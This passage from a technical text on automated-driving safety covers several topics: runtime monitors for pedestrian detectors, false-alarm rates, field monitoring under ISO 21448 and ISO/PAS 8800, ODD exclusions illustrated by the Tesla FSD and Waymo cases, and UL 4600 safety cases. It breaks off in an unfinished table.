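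Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as lying wholly inside the ODD because developers generally collect training data to represent it. They acknowledge that the distribution may extend outside the ODD. A monitor trained on the purchased motorway pictures in the earlier example would raise no alarm if the car strayed onto a motorway. An ODD monitor therefore needs its own sources of information, such as a map, a rain sensor or a thermometer. Developers can also use an ODD monitor to restrict where the car drives, which the next section covers.

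Aviation researchers have also proposed monitoring the network's internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes monitoring of a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal activity lacks the features that the prediction normally relies on. The monitor could then reject a prediction even when the image looks normal and the network is confident. However, this requires engineers to know which internal features matter.

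### Why unusual inputs are a poor proxy for errors

Researchers have put most of their effort into detecting unusual inputs, in the belief that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on the rest. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. They define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer *Ω(x)*:

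*D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}*

A perfect monitor would reject every input outside this set and none inside it. The training distribution is a different set. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, in which case rejecting the image makes the system less available for no benefit. It may also get a familiar image wrong, and a monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity misses the error.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening photographs in steps, starting from the originals at a brightness factor of 1. The table uses the classifier's accuracy to show what is lost with each decision a monitor could make.

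| Brightness factor | Correct answers among the images, lost if the monitor rejects them all | Wrong answers among the images, let through if it accepts them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62.1% |

At factor 2, the network answers correctly on four out of five images. An "out-of-distribution" threshold below factor 2 would reject those correct answers along with the errors, while a threshold above it would accept the one answer in five that is wrong. Even a monitor that sorts the images perfectly by this threshold accepts the network's errors on unaltered images.

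The researchers then tested six monitors on two network designs and 27 sets of outliers. Very good scores for detecting outliers could give a false impression of safety, and they did not identify the monitor that caught errors best. Monitors also improved when the researchers built them from data without the images that the network misclassified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, uses the same standard, by which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is in distribution.

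Even this standard is not quite right for a car, because it counts every wrong answer equally. The developer should score a monitor on the errors that contribute to hazardous behaviour.

A team can measure errors only on data it has collected and labelled, so in a condition that nobody has thought of, an unfamiliar input may be the only warning available. This justifies using a monitor for unusual inputs as an extra precaution, but it does not justify claiming that the monitor catches missed pedestrians because it catches outliers. The monitor will also miss some outliers. Dietterich's slides *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) describe an experiment in which a network trained on six classes of image was shown four new classes. Many of the new images landed among the known classes in the network's internal representation, where no monitor based on that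 representation could separate them. A network learns the features it needs for its training task, and these may not include the features that distinguish a new object from the known classes.

### Monitors for pedestrian detectors

SMIRK, a research prototype of pedestrian emergency braking, pairs a pedestrian detector with an out-of-distribution detector. This design matches what Henriksson and colleagues call a safety cage, which lets a network reject input that does not resemble its training data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK's machine learning component.

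If an emergency braking system discards the detections its monitor rejects, the monitor can prevent needless braking for a strangely shaped shadow. But it can also cancel braking for a real person in unusual clothing whom the detector had correctly found. The monitor cannot help when the detector misses a person, because there is no detection to reject. This kind of monitor therefore protects mainly against false detections, and a team whose problem is missed pedestrians needs a different safeguard.

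One alternative is to check how detections develop over time. Yang and Wang write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about changing quantities, and a program turns each rule into a monitor. One of their examples is

*G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))*

*G* means "always" and *F[0, 0.1]* means "at some point within 0.1 seconds". The rule requires the detector's confidence in any pedestrian closer than 30 metres to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Their experiment used a stricter rule that required confidence to exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames in which the pedestrian was within 30 metres.

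The monitor was tested on a detector in a driving simulator. In 100 hard scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, the car turned a corner into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised an alarm because someone so close had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor gave no false alarms, and it needed less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

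These are good results for such a cheap component, but the samples are small. With 29 of 31 detected, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario, or about two false alarms an hour if each scenario lasts a minute (an illustrative figure). The 29 detections also don't show how many collisions would be avoided.

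The two misses matter most for the reflective strips. In both, the detector had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, and the rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has the true label of every object. A car on the road doesn't, so it would need another source of evidence, such as a thermal camera, and the monitor would then be another form of redundancy.

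### False alarms when danger is rare

A monitor can look accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 camera frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous frames and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million frames, the results would be as follows (all figures are illustrative):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
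| Dangerous frames | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless frames | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every ten seconds. In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous frames, *r* the share of them that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*rp / (rp + f(1 − p))*

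For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or 1 false alarm per 11,000 harmless frames.

A developer could require three alarms in a row to reduce false alarms. However, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next, and the rate would probably stay above the one in a million frames expected if false alarms were independent. Waiting for two more frames also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

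Using the monitor where danger is common helps more. If 1 frame in 50 is dangerous when the sun is low and the road is wet, about 65% of the same monitor's alarms are correct in those conditions. This works only for conditions that the team already knows about and the car can recognise.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on the response. Easing off the accelerator unnecessarily does little harm, whereas emergency braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas for four years. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), it closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. That finding applies only to those cars and the braking that occurred in them.

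### What happens after release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 and clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 cover field monitoring. ISO gives "field monitoring of SOTIF incidents" as an example of an operation-phase measure. The headings of the 2022 standard and the 2024 draft suggest the following sequence. The last column applies it to the low-sun example after the developer has added the thermal camera.

| Step | ISO 21448:2022 | ISO/PAS 8800 (draft) | What the developer might do |
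|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 13.3, topics for observation | 14.7, field data collection | Record how often cars meet low sun on wet roads, and sample what the detector does there |
| Evaluate | 13.4, issue evaluation and resolution | 14.8.1, field risk evaluation | Recalculate the risk with the measured figures |
| Act | 13.4 | 14.8.2, countermeasures; 14.8.3, retraining and redeployment | Restrict the function now, and retrain the detector for a later release |
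| Review the safety argument | No separate heading | 14.5, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument | Replace the assumptions that proved wrong |

Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it does harm. Crashes are rare and reveal a failure only after the harm is done. A car can record near misses by itself, such as hard braking, sharp steering and passing too close to someone.

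Other near misses do not appear in such data. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car keeps the required two metres and records no problem, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich proposes research on computing what would have happened without the evasive action. Until that works, a developer should also label a random sample of ordinary drives, because a car that uploads data only after an alarm or a hard brake sends nothing about a pedestrian whom both the detector and the monitor missed.

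The evaluation can show an unacceptable risk before any crash. The thermal camera brought the low-sun risk to 10⁻⁹ per hour, exactly the limit, on the assumption that cars spend 0.5% of their driving time in that condition. If field data show that customers spend 2% of their time in it, the risk is 4 × 10⁻⁹, four times the limit. A million cars driving 400 hours a year would have 1.6 hazardous events a year instead of 0.4, and a developer that counted only those events could need several years to be sure of the difference. Measuring the exposure takes a few weeks in the right season. (The field figures are illustrative.)

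The same kinds of countermeasures are available as before release, but deploying them quickly matters more because customers are already exposed to the risk. A software update that lowers the car's speed in the triggering condition can go out long before a retrained detector.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 links field data to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, chosen so that crossing the threshold casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case. An ordinary performance metric, such as average precision, can improve even while one of these claims becomes false.

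For the low-sun example, a developer could use indicators like these (the thresholds are the illustrative figures from the earlier calculation):

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cars seldom meet low sun on wet roads | Share of driving time in the condition | 0.5% |
| The detector rarely misses pedestrians there | Misses per pedestrian conflict, from labelled samples | 1 in 1,000 |
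| The original safeguards cover most misses | Failures of the safeguards per missed pedestrian | 1 in 10 |
| The thermal camera covers most of the rest | Failures of the camera when everything else has failed | 1 in 100 |

The first indicator is easy to measure, but the last is very hard to measure because, by these figures, the detector and the original safeguards fail together only once in ten million hours. To support that claim, the developer would have to rely on track tests or on a substitute measure, such as how often the thermal camera misses pedestrians whom the other sensors detect in glare.

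If the number of alarms falls after an update, the detector may have improved or the monitor may have become less sensitive. Labelling a random sample of drives can show which happened. When an indicator crosses its threshold, part of the safety argument no longer holds and the developer has to reassess the risk, which may still be acceptable.

### Tesla's reduced-visibility investigation

A current US investigation concerns both kinds of monitoring. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. That software is a runtime monitor, and one of its responses is to alert the driver.

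NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes described in Tesla's responses, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this step typically precedes a recall and that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

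Field evidence can be slow to lead to protection. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so a low crash count from a fleet with these limits would be weak evidence of low risk.

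NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks Tesla how long each stage of the monitor's reaction takes: from an obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to the system disengaging. It also asks for the alert thresholds, the counts of true and false alarms, and the conditions that the system cannot recognise. This information is needed to judge whether the monitor reduces the risk.

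In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and what trade-offs resulted from Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections and needless braking. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may take longer to react to a real one. NHTSA sees signs in the nine crashes that drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to step in.

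Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The investigation appears still to be open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article dated 5 December, describes the case as under way and mentions no recall, but it carries a notice that AI generated it from public information. NHTSA has raised concerns about the monitor but has not yet concluded that it is defective.

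## Excluding the condition from the operational design domain

When a risk is too high and a repair is months away, the developer can stop the car from driving itself in the condition that causes the risk. In the low-sun example, the car would no longer drive itself towards a low sun on a wet road. ISO 21448 covers such measures in clause 8.3.3, "Functional restrictions". Excluding a condition from the operational design domain (ODD) is the strictest restriction. A milder one lets the car keep driving itself with reduced abilities, for instance at a lower speed.

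*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), a paper on computing systems in general, defines the ODD as a set of pairs (*u*, *c*), where *u* is the utility the system provides and *c* is the context in which it provides it. This definition covers both excluding a condition and restricting what the system does in it. If the utility is the car's speed, a developer can exclude low sun on a wet road by deleting every pair with that context. A developer who deletes only the pairs in that context with speeds above 30 km/h has restricted the speed, and still has to show that the risk at 30 km/h meets the acceptance criterion.

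### What makes an exclusion effective

An exclusion reduces risk only if it changes where, when or how the car drives. The developer must be able to describe the condition, and the car or its operator must detect it in time. Something must then stop the car from driving in it, and the car needs a safe response in case the condition begins during a drive. The table applies these requirements to five candidate conditions.

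| Condition | Can people describe it? | Can the car detect it in time? | Can the developer enforce it? | Is there a safe response during a drive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night driving | Yes, by the sun's position | Yes, before the trip starts | Yes | Yes, because the trip can end before dark |
| Heavy rain | Yes, with a threshold such as visibility | Usually, from forecasts and a rain sensor | Yes | Usually, by slowing down and then stopping somewhere safe |
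| Low sun on a wet road | Yes, by the sun's angle and recent rain | Mostly | Yes, by route and time of day | Difficult if the car turns a corner into the glare |
| A fallen mattress | Yes | Only by seeing it | No | Only if the car sees it early enough |
| "Images the network finds unusual" | No | Only as well as the monitor works | Only through the monitor | Depends on how early the alarm comes |

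Night is the easiest condition to exclude because software can calculate the time of sunset for any place and date. But excluding night does not exclude all darkness, so a detector that fails in the dark could still fail in an unlit tunnel during the day.

Software can compare the sun's height and direction with the heading of each road on the route, but it cannot easily determine whether a cloud or a building will block the glare. The developer can ignore clouds and buildings and exclude every wet road that faces a low sun. This might rule out 2% of driving time (an illustrative figure) to avoid a danger present in 0.5% of it, but the car can reliably check whether the exclusion applies. Conrad and Schildbach made the same kind of trade-off when they raised their planner's lowest permitted air temperature to +4 °C. A thermometer can identify weather in which ice is likely, although it cannot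 detect individual patches.

Excluding fallen mattresses from the ODD achieves nothing, because the car can brake if it detects the mattress in time, and if it doesn't, it cannot detect that it has left its ODD. A general speed limit would help more. Suppose the car reliably detects a mattress at 40 metres, responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² (illustrative figures). It can then stop in time from about 64 km/h, whereas from 100 km/h it would need 91 metres. The limit has to apply on every road where a mattress might lie, and it would not help if the detector missed the mattress altogether.

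"Images that are unusual for the network" is a poor exclusion for a different reason. It is defined by the network's response, so a developer can't put it on a map or explain it to a driver, and it may change whenever the network is retrained. Enforcing it would also depend entirely on a monitor for unusual inputs. Dietterich states that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty, and tests by Henriksson and colleagues show that such a monitor can reject many ordinary images. A monitor alarm is a good reason for caution during a drive, but it can't define where the car is allowed to go.

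Sometimes people outside the car detect the condition. New California rules let emergency officials electronically ask a manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* adds that the officials can extend the restriction. This suits a fire or a police cordon, which lasts for hours and has a boundary someone can draw on a map. It is too slow for a sudden hazard, because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 1.7 kilometres in two minutes.

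### When the condition begins during a drive

Leaving the ODD can itself lead to hazardous behaviour, so the driver or the system has to respond. ISO defines this response, called fallback, as either continuing the drive or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. A minimal risk condition reduces the risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip, for example by having it stopped in a lay-by.

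How quickly the car must leave the condition depends on the risk. Without the thermal camera, the low-sun risk was 100 times the limit. If exclusion is the only measure, it has to cut the time the car spends in low sun by 99%, from 0.5% of driving time to 0.005%, or 0.18 seconds per hour.

Suppose the car sometimes meets unexpected glare and then needs 30 seconds (an illustrative figure) to reach a safe place. The limit is then one such event in about 167 hours, or two to three a year if the car drives 400 hours a year. A car that merely reacts to glare would probably exceed this limit in a rainy region, so the developer has to rely mainly on planning the route and departure time. The calculation leaves out the danger of the exit itself, for example when the car stops beside fast traffic.

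Excluding the condition can also move risk elsewhere. If the car avoids a sunlit main road by taking side streets, it may meet more pedestrians. If a person takes the wheel, the glare affects that person instead. The developer should therefore compare the risk of the excluded driving with the risk of whatever replaces it.

### Drivers who use the system outside its domain

If a driver activates an automated system outside the ODD given in the user manual, that is direct misuse, which ISO 21448 treats as a potential triggering condition. The misuse stays in the analysis even if the vehicle has a localisation component that prevents activation there. A team that relies on this safeguard has to consider how it could fail, for example because the map is out of date.

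Suppose a developer finds that a level 2 system misses pedestrians at night and excludes night driving only in the manual. A driver switches the system on after dark, and the car fails to slow down for someone crossing. The failure the developer meant to exclude now occurs through misuse. A note to ISO's definition of misuse allows direct misuse to be part of a triggering condition, alongside other conditions of the scenario. Here the triggering condition would include both the activation at night and the pedestrian.

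Blocking activation after dark is much better, but it can create a new hazard. ISO gives the example of mode confusion, in which a driver believes a function is active when it is not. A driver whose system switched off at dusk may still expect the car to brake. ISO also notes in the standard's introduction that users need to understand a function's limitations. This favours simple boundaries, because "not after sunset" is easier to remember than a combination of sun angle, recent rain and compass heading.

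In a robotaxi, the operator decides where the car goes, so a passenger usually cannot activate the automated driving system outside its ODD. A level 5 system has no ODD boundary to tighten because ISO lists its ODD as unlimited. Excluding snow would make it a level 4 system.

### Learning the boundary from observed failures

A program, rather than a person, can propose the ODD boundary by finding which observable conditions precede failures. Torfah and Seshia's 2022 workshop paper, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, describes a framework for this. The framework treats the system as a black box, so the program needs to observe the system's behavior but not the workings of the network inside it. It produces a runtime monitor that uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD. Predicting the exit matters because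 the car needs time to respond.

The method combines counterexample-guided refinement, in which a program corrects a rule by finding cases where it is wrong, with conformance testing, which checks how well the rule agrees with the system's actual behaviour. For the low-sun example, a team could proceed like this:

1. It simulates drives with different sun angles, road surfaces and speeds, and records which ones end in a safety violation.
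2. A program finds a rule that predicts the violations from things the car can measure.
3. The team runs new simulations and looks for violations that the rule failed to predict, and for harmless drives that it would have forbidden.
4. It adds these counterexamples to the data and repeats the process until the rule is accurate enough.

Restricting the rule to things the car can measure is a strength because it excludes boundaries the car couldn't apply. For example, a search might show that the detector misses people in reflective strips, but a car that can't detect the strips can't use them as a boundary. The program would have to find a measurable substitute, such as night-time on roads with planned works, or report that no good rule exists.

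Torfah and colleagues evaluated the approach in a case study from autonomous driving. One case study can show that the method is workable, but not that the boundaries it learns are safe enough for the road. The accuracy that a car needs makes this a demanding standard. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, the number of independent runs sufficient to estimate a rule's error rate to within *ε*, with confidence 1 − *δ*, is

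*n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)*

For an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this gives about 18,400 runs, which is feasible in a simulator. But if only 1% of the runs are dangerous, a rule that permits every run is wrong just 1% of the time. The team therefore has to measure the rule's errors among the dangerous runs separately. The guarantee also applies only to the simulator and the mix of conditions the team sampled.

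Torfah and Seshia define the ODD as the conditions in which using the learned components does not endanger the system's safety. Under ISO 21448, the developer specifies the ODD, so a learned boundary is only a proposed new specification. Someone still has to decide whether to accept it or repair the car in the conditions it rules out.

*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, explains that such methods are needed because existing work neither expressed the ODD directly in quantitative terms nor offered a general monitoring strategy for systems that learn. Researchers are still working on both problems. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) connects a network's uncertainty with the ODD while the system is running, and *Defining Operational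 Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) addresses how to derive operating conditions from data. In a December 2025 talk, *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Torfah still described unpredictability as an obstacle to using machine learning in safety-critical systems.

A car might one day restrict its own operational design domain. Dietterich asks which repairs an AI system could safely make on its own and suggests adding a new hazard region to the path planner. This seems a reasonable place to start, since adding a region is easier to check and undo than retraining a detector. Such changes would still need limits, because a car that suddenly stops using a road may stop in a dangerous place or take a worse route.

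### The limits of a level 3 system

The level 3 BMW system that Werling and colleagues describe is limited to motorway traffic jams and 60 km/h. The car can check these limits because a map can identify the motorway, the sensors can detect slow traffic around the car, and the car measures its own speed.

These limits exclude many dangers. Motorways have no pedestrian crossings, and a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in about 28 metres from 60 km/h, compared with 130 metres from 130 km/h. The limits also mean that the system regularly leaves its operational design domain, because every traffic jam ends. The driver must then be ready to take over, although the system can keep to its speed limit while it waits for a response.

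Some of the triggering conditions described earlier remain inside the operational design domain. A road worker in reflective strips may walk between the queuing cars, and low sun can shine on a wet motorway. BMW would have to address these in other ways, or show that the risk is acceptable at low speed.

### Waymo's flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, restricted its service several times in 2026 after its cars handled some conditions badly. One case began on 20 April, when an unoccupied car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The main problem was therefore the lack of a safe response rather than a failure of perception.

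On the same day, Waymo excluded additional conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. It applied the restriction to all 3,791 affected vehicles, which it could do because it owns them. Transport Topics reports that Waymo also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio, where the incident happened. The restriction keeps cars away from places where a flood is likely, so it does not depend on the car recognising a flood, but it also prevents some trips on roads that turn out to be dry.

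Freeway construction zones proved harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to July, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) describes the later incidents, based on new recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its awareness of closures |
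| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 9 November | Waymo records 11 more incidents involving closed freeway lanes |
| 11 November | The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |

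Waymo traced the earlier incidents to its system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that cannot recognise a construction zone cannot reliably keep out of one, so an exclusion limited to construction zones would have failed in the same way as an exclusion for the fallen mattress. Waymo could map planned closures, but this would miss lanes that crews close without notice. Excluding all freeways works because the car can reliably identify them from a map.

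The June software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one, but this was evidently not enough. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited recurring incursions despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) states that Waymo was still working on a remedy and that nobody had reported a collision or injury in the closed-lane events.

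The lack of injuries is reassuring, but 11 incidents are too few to show that workers in a closed lane are safe. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo cites a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. Before allowing Waymo back on freeways, the DMV still wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requirement resembles the condition in the 2019 text of ISO 21448 that no scenario may be systematically unacceptable, whatever the average risk.

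### Can a team define its failures away?

Because the developer specifies the ODD, a team could remove a failure from its test results by narrowing the ODD, without changing the car. If the detector misses road workers at night, for example, the team could exclude roadworks at night from the ODD, remove the failing tests and report a lower failure rate. With enough exclusions, any detector could appear to have no failures within its ODD.

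This objection is correct about exclusions that are documented but not enforced. If the car still drives past roadworks at night, the risk is unchanged, and each encounter is now an ODD exit that the car doesn't notice. An enforced exclusion keeps the car away from the workers, which reduces the risk without improving the detector. This is a legitimate result as long as the team doesn't claim that the detector has improved.

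Supporters of restrictions can reply that developers have a reason to avoid excessive exclusions, since each one makes the car less useful, but this discourages only exclusions that customers notice. As an illustration, ten independent exclusions that each remove 2% of driving time would leave only 82% of it. During Waymo's earlier freeway restriction, detours could make passengers' rides longer, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. But a team loses almost nothing by excluding a rare condition on paper, and test generators are good at finding rare conditions.

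More exclusions also mean more exits from the ODD, and this is a better reply because it concerns safety. Suppose, for illustration, that one exit in ten million leads to a hazardous event and the car leaves its ODD once in 50 hours. Exits alone then cause 2 × 10⁻⁹ hazardous events per hour, twice the limit in the low-sun example. The reply depends on including exits in the analysis, because a team that counts only failures inside the ODD can keep adding exclusions without seeing this risk.

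The remaining safeguard is that the developer must justify the boundary to someone else. California's DMV approves the area where Waymo may operate, and approved an expansion in Northern California on 21 November 2025. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reports that a revision of the state's rules would also require manufacturers to submit safety cases for review. After the flood recall, NHTSA recorded Waymo's restriction as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. But Waymo had itself called the restriction interim, so NHTSA's response does not show that it would reject a permanent exclusion.

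A reviewer can test a proposed exclusion by asking what will keep the car out of the condition. For low sun on a wet road, the developer can point to the route planner. For people wearing reflective strips, the developer has no good answer, because a car cannot control what people wear. The developer could exclude the streets or hours in which such people are likely to appear, but this would also rule out every other trip on those streets or at those hours. If that is too restrictive, the strips stay inside the ODD and the car has to cope with them.

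## Justifying the decision in a safety case

A developer has to convince other people that the remaining risk is acceptable, whichever response it chooses. It sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which contains claims about the vehicle or its surroundings, evidence (test results, analyses and other observations), and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) gives the example of a claim that the system avoids pedestrians, supported by the argument that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. This divides the claim into three subclaims, each with its own evidence: the car detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them. One false subclaim is enough to undermine the main claim, because good steering and brakes do not help if the detector misses someone in low sun.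 A car whose radar can also start the braking needs a further subclaim about the radar.

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes these arguments as usually inductive, meaning that their premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. It calls an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A test failure can show that a premise is false, for example if the detector misses more people than the developer stated. It can also show that the argument is not valid. If the stated miss rate is right but glare also blinds the safeguards, the inference from the miss rate to the vehicle's risk is too weak.

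### What UL 4600 requires

UL calls the topics listed in UL 4600 "prompt elements". Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety company Edge Case Research, say the lists include hazards to make designers ask whether they have thought of each one.

The scope of the third edition (UL, 2023) requires developers to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. They do not have to make the car work in every listed situation. The table applies some of the topics in that scope to low sun on a wet road.

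| Topic | What the safety case has to cover | Low-sun example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Whether excluding a condition creates an unacceptable risk of its own | What the car does if glare begins during a trip |
| Machine learning | The effects of incomplete or biased training data and of inaccurate simulation | Whether the training images include low sun on wet roads, and whether simulated glare resembles real glare |
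| Unknowns | Unstructured surroundings, and new kinds of object or behaviour | Whether the car copes with people and conditions that nobody listed |
| Feedback from operation | Field data, updates and changes in the environment over the vehicle's life | Whether cars really spend 0.5% of their driving time in the condition |

UL's examples of unstructured surroundings include a field used for overflow parking, with cows and hay bales but no lane markings. A developer that does not want to cover such places has to exclude them explicitly. The prompts can remind a team of a hazard it forgot, but completing the list does not show that the team has found every hazard.

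UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. A team therefore cannot use the standard to decide whether 10⁻⁹ hazardous events per hour is low enough. Two developers could conform to UL 4600 with very different risk limits, so conformity is evidence of a complete and traceable argument rather than of a particular level of safety. UL also permits developers to use ISO 21448 but does not require it.

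An independent assessor checks the safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, the assessor can work for the developer, and the developer need not publish the case. Keeping the case private protects commercial secrets, but outsiders may then learn that a car conforms to the standard without learning what risk its maker accepted.

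UL (2019) is a free early version of the standard that the standards panel voted on in December 2019, and the vast majority of it is the same as the first edition. UL revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards and risks, assessment, and sensors in the second edition, and these are among the parts that matter most for a detector failure. A team can learn the approach from the free version but should check its safety case against the current third edition.

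### The AI argument in ISO/PAS 8800

A safety case under UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and the services it depends on, while the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the AI elements. In the introduction to the August 2024 draft, ISO describes this argument as specific to each project and concentrates on principles for building it.

Clause 8 of the draft sets general requirements for the argument. Its headings cover context, categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and evaluation of the result. Annex B gives an example of an argument for an AI-based vehicle function, with a pattern for supervised machine learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The annex is informative (not binding), so a developer can follow clause 8 and organise the argument differently from the example.

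Annex B also uses "assurance claim points", which are meant to increase confidence in the argument. ISO's examples concern an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. For a retrained low-sun detector, a team could justify these three points separately:

- The assumption is that cars spend 0.5% of their driving time in low sun on wet roads.
- The inference is that fewer missed pedestrians mean a proportionally lower risk of a hazardous event.
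- The evidence is a set of test encounters, which has to resemble encounters on the road.

Separating them is useful because readers can overlook a doubtful inference when the test result is precise. In this example the inference is the weakest of the three, for reasons given in the comparison of responses below.

The target for the AI argument, here at most 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 conflicts, comes from the vehicle's safety case, which must justify this limit.

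### A test failure as counter-evidence

Suppose a developer claims that its car detects pedestrians throughout the ODD, and a test then shows that it misses some in low sun. The failure is counter-evidence, which safety engineers also call a defeater because it can defeat a claim or a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, want a safety case to withstand such objections and recommend "dialectical examination", in which people argue against it as well as for it. The developer can answer the failure in three ways:

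| Answer | Change to the safety case | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
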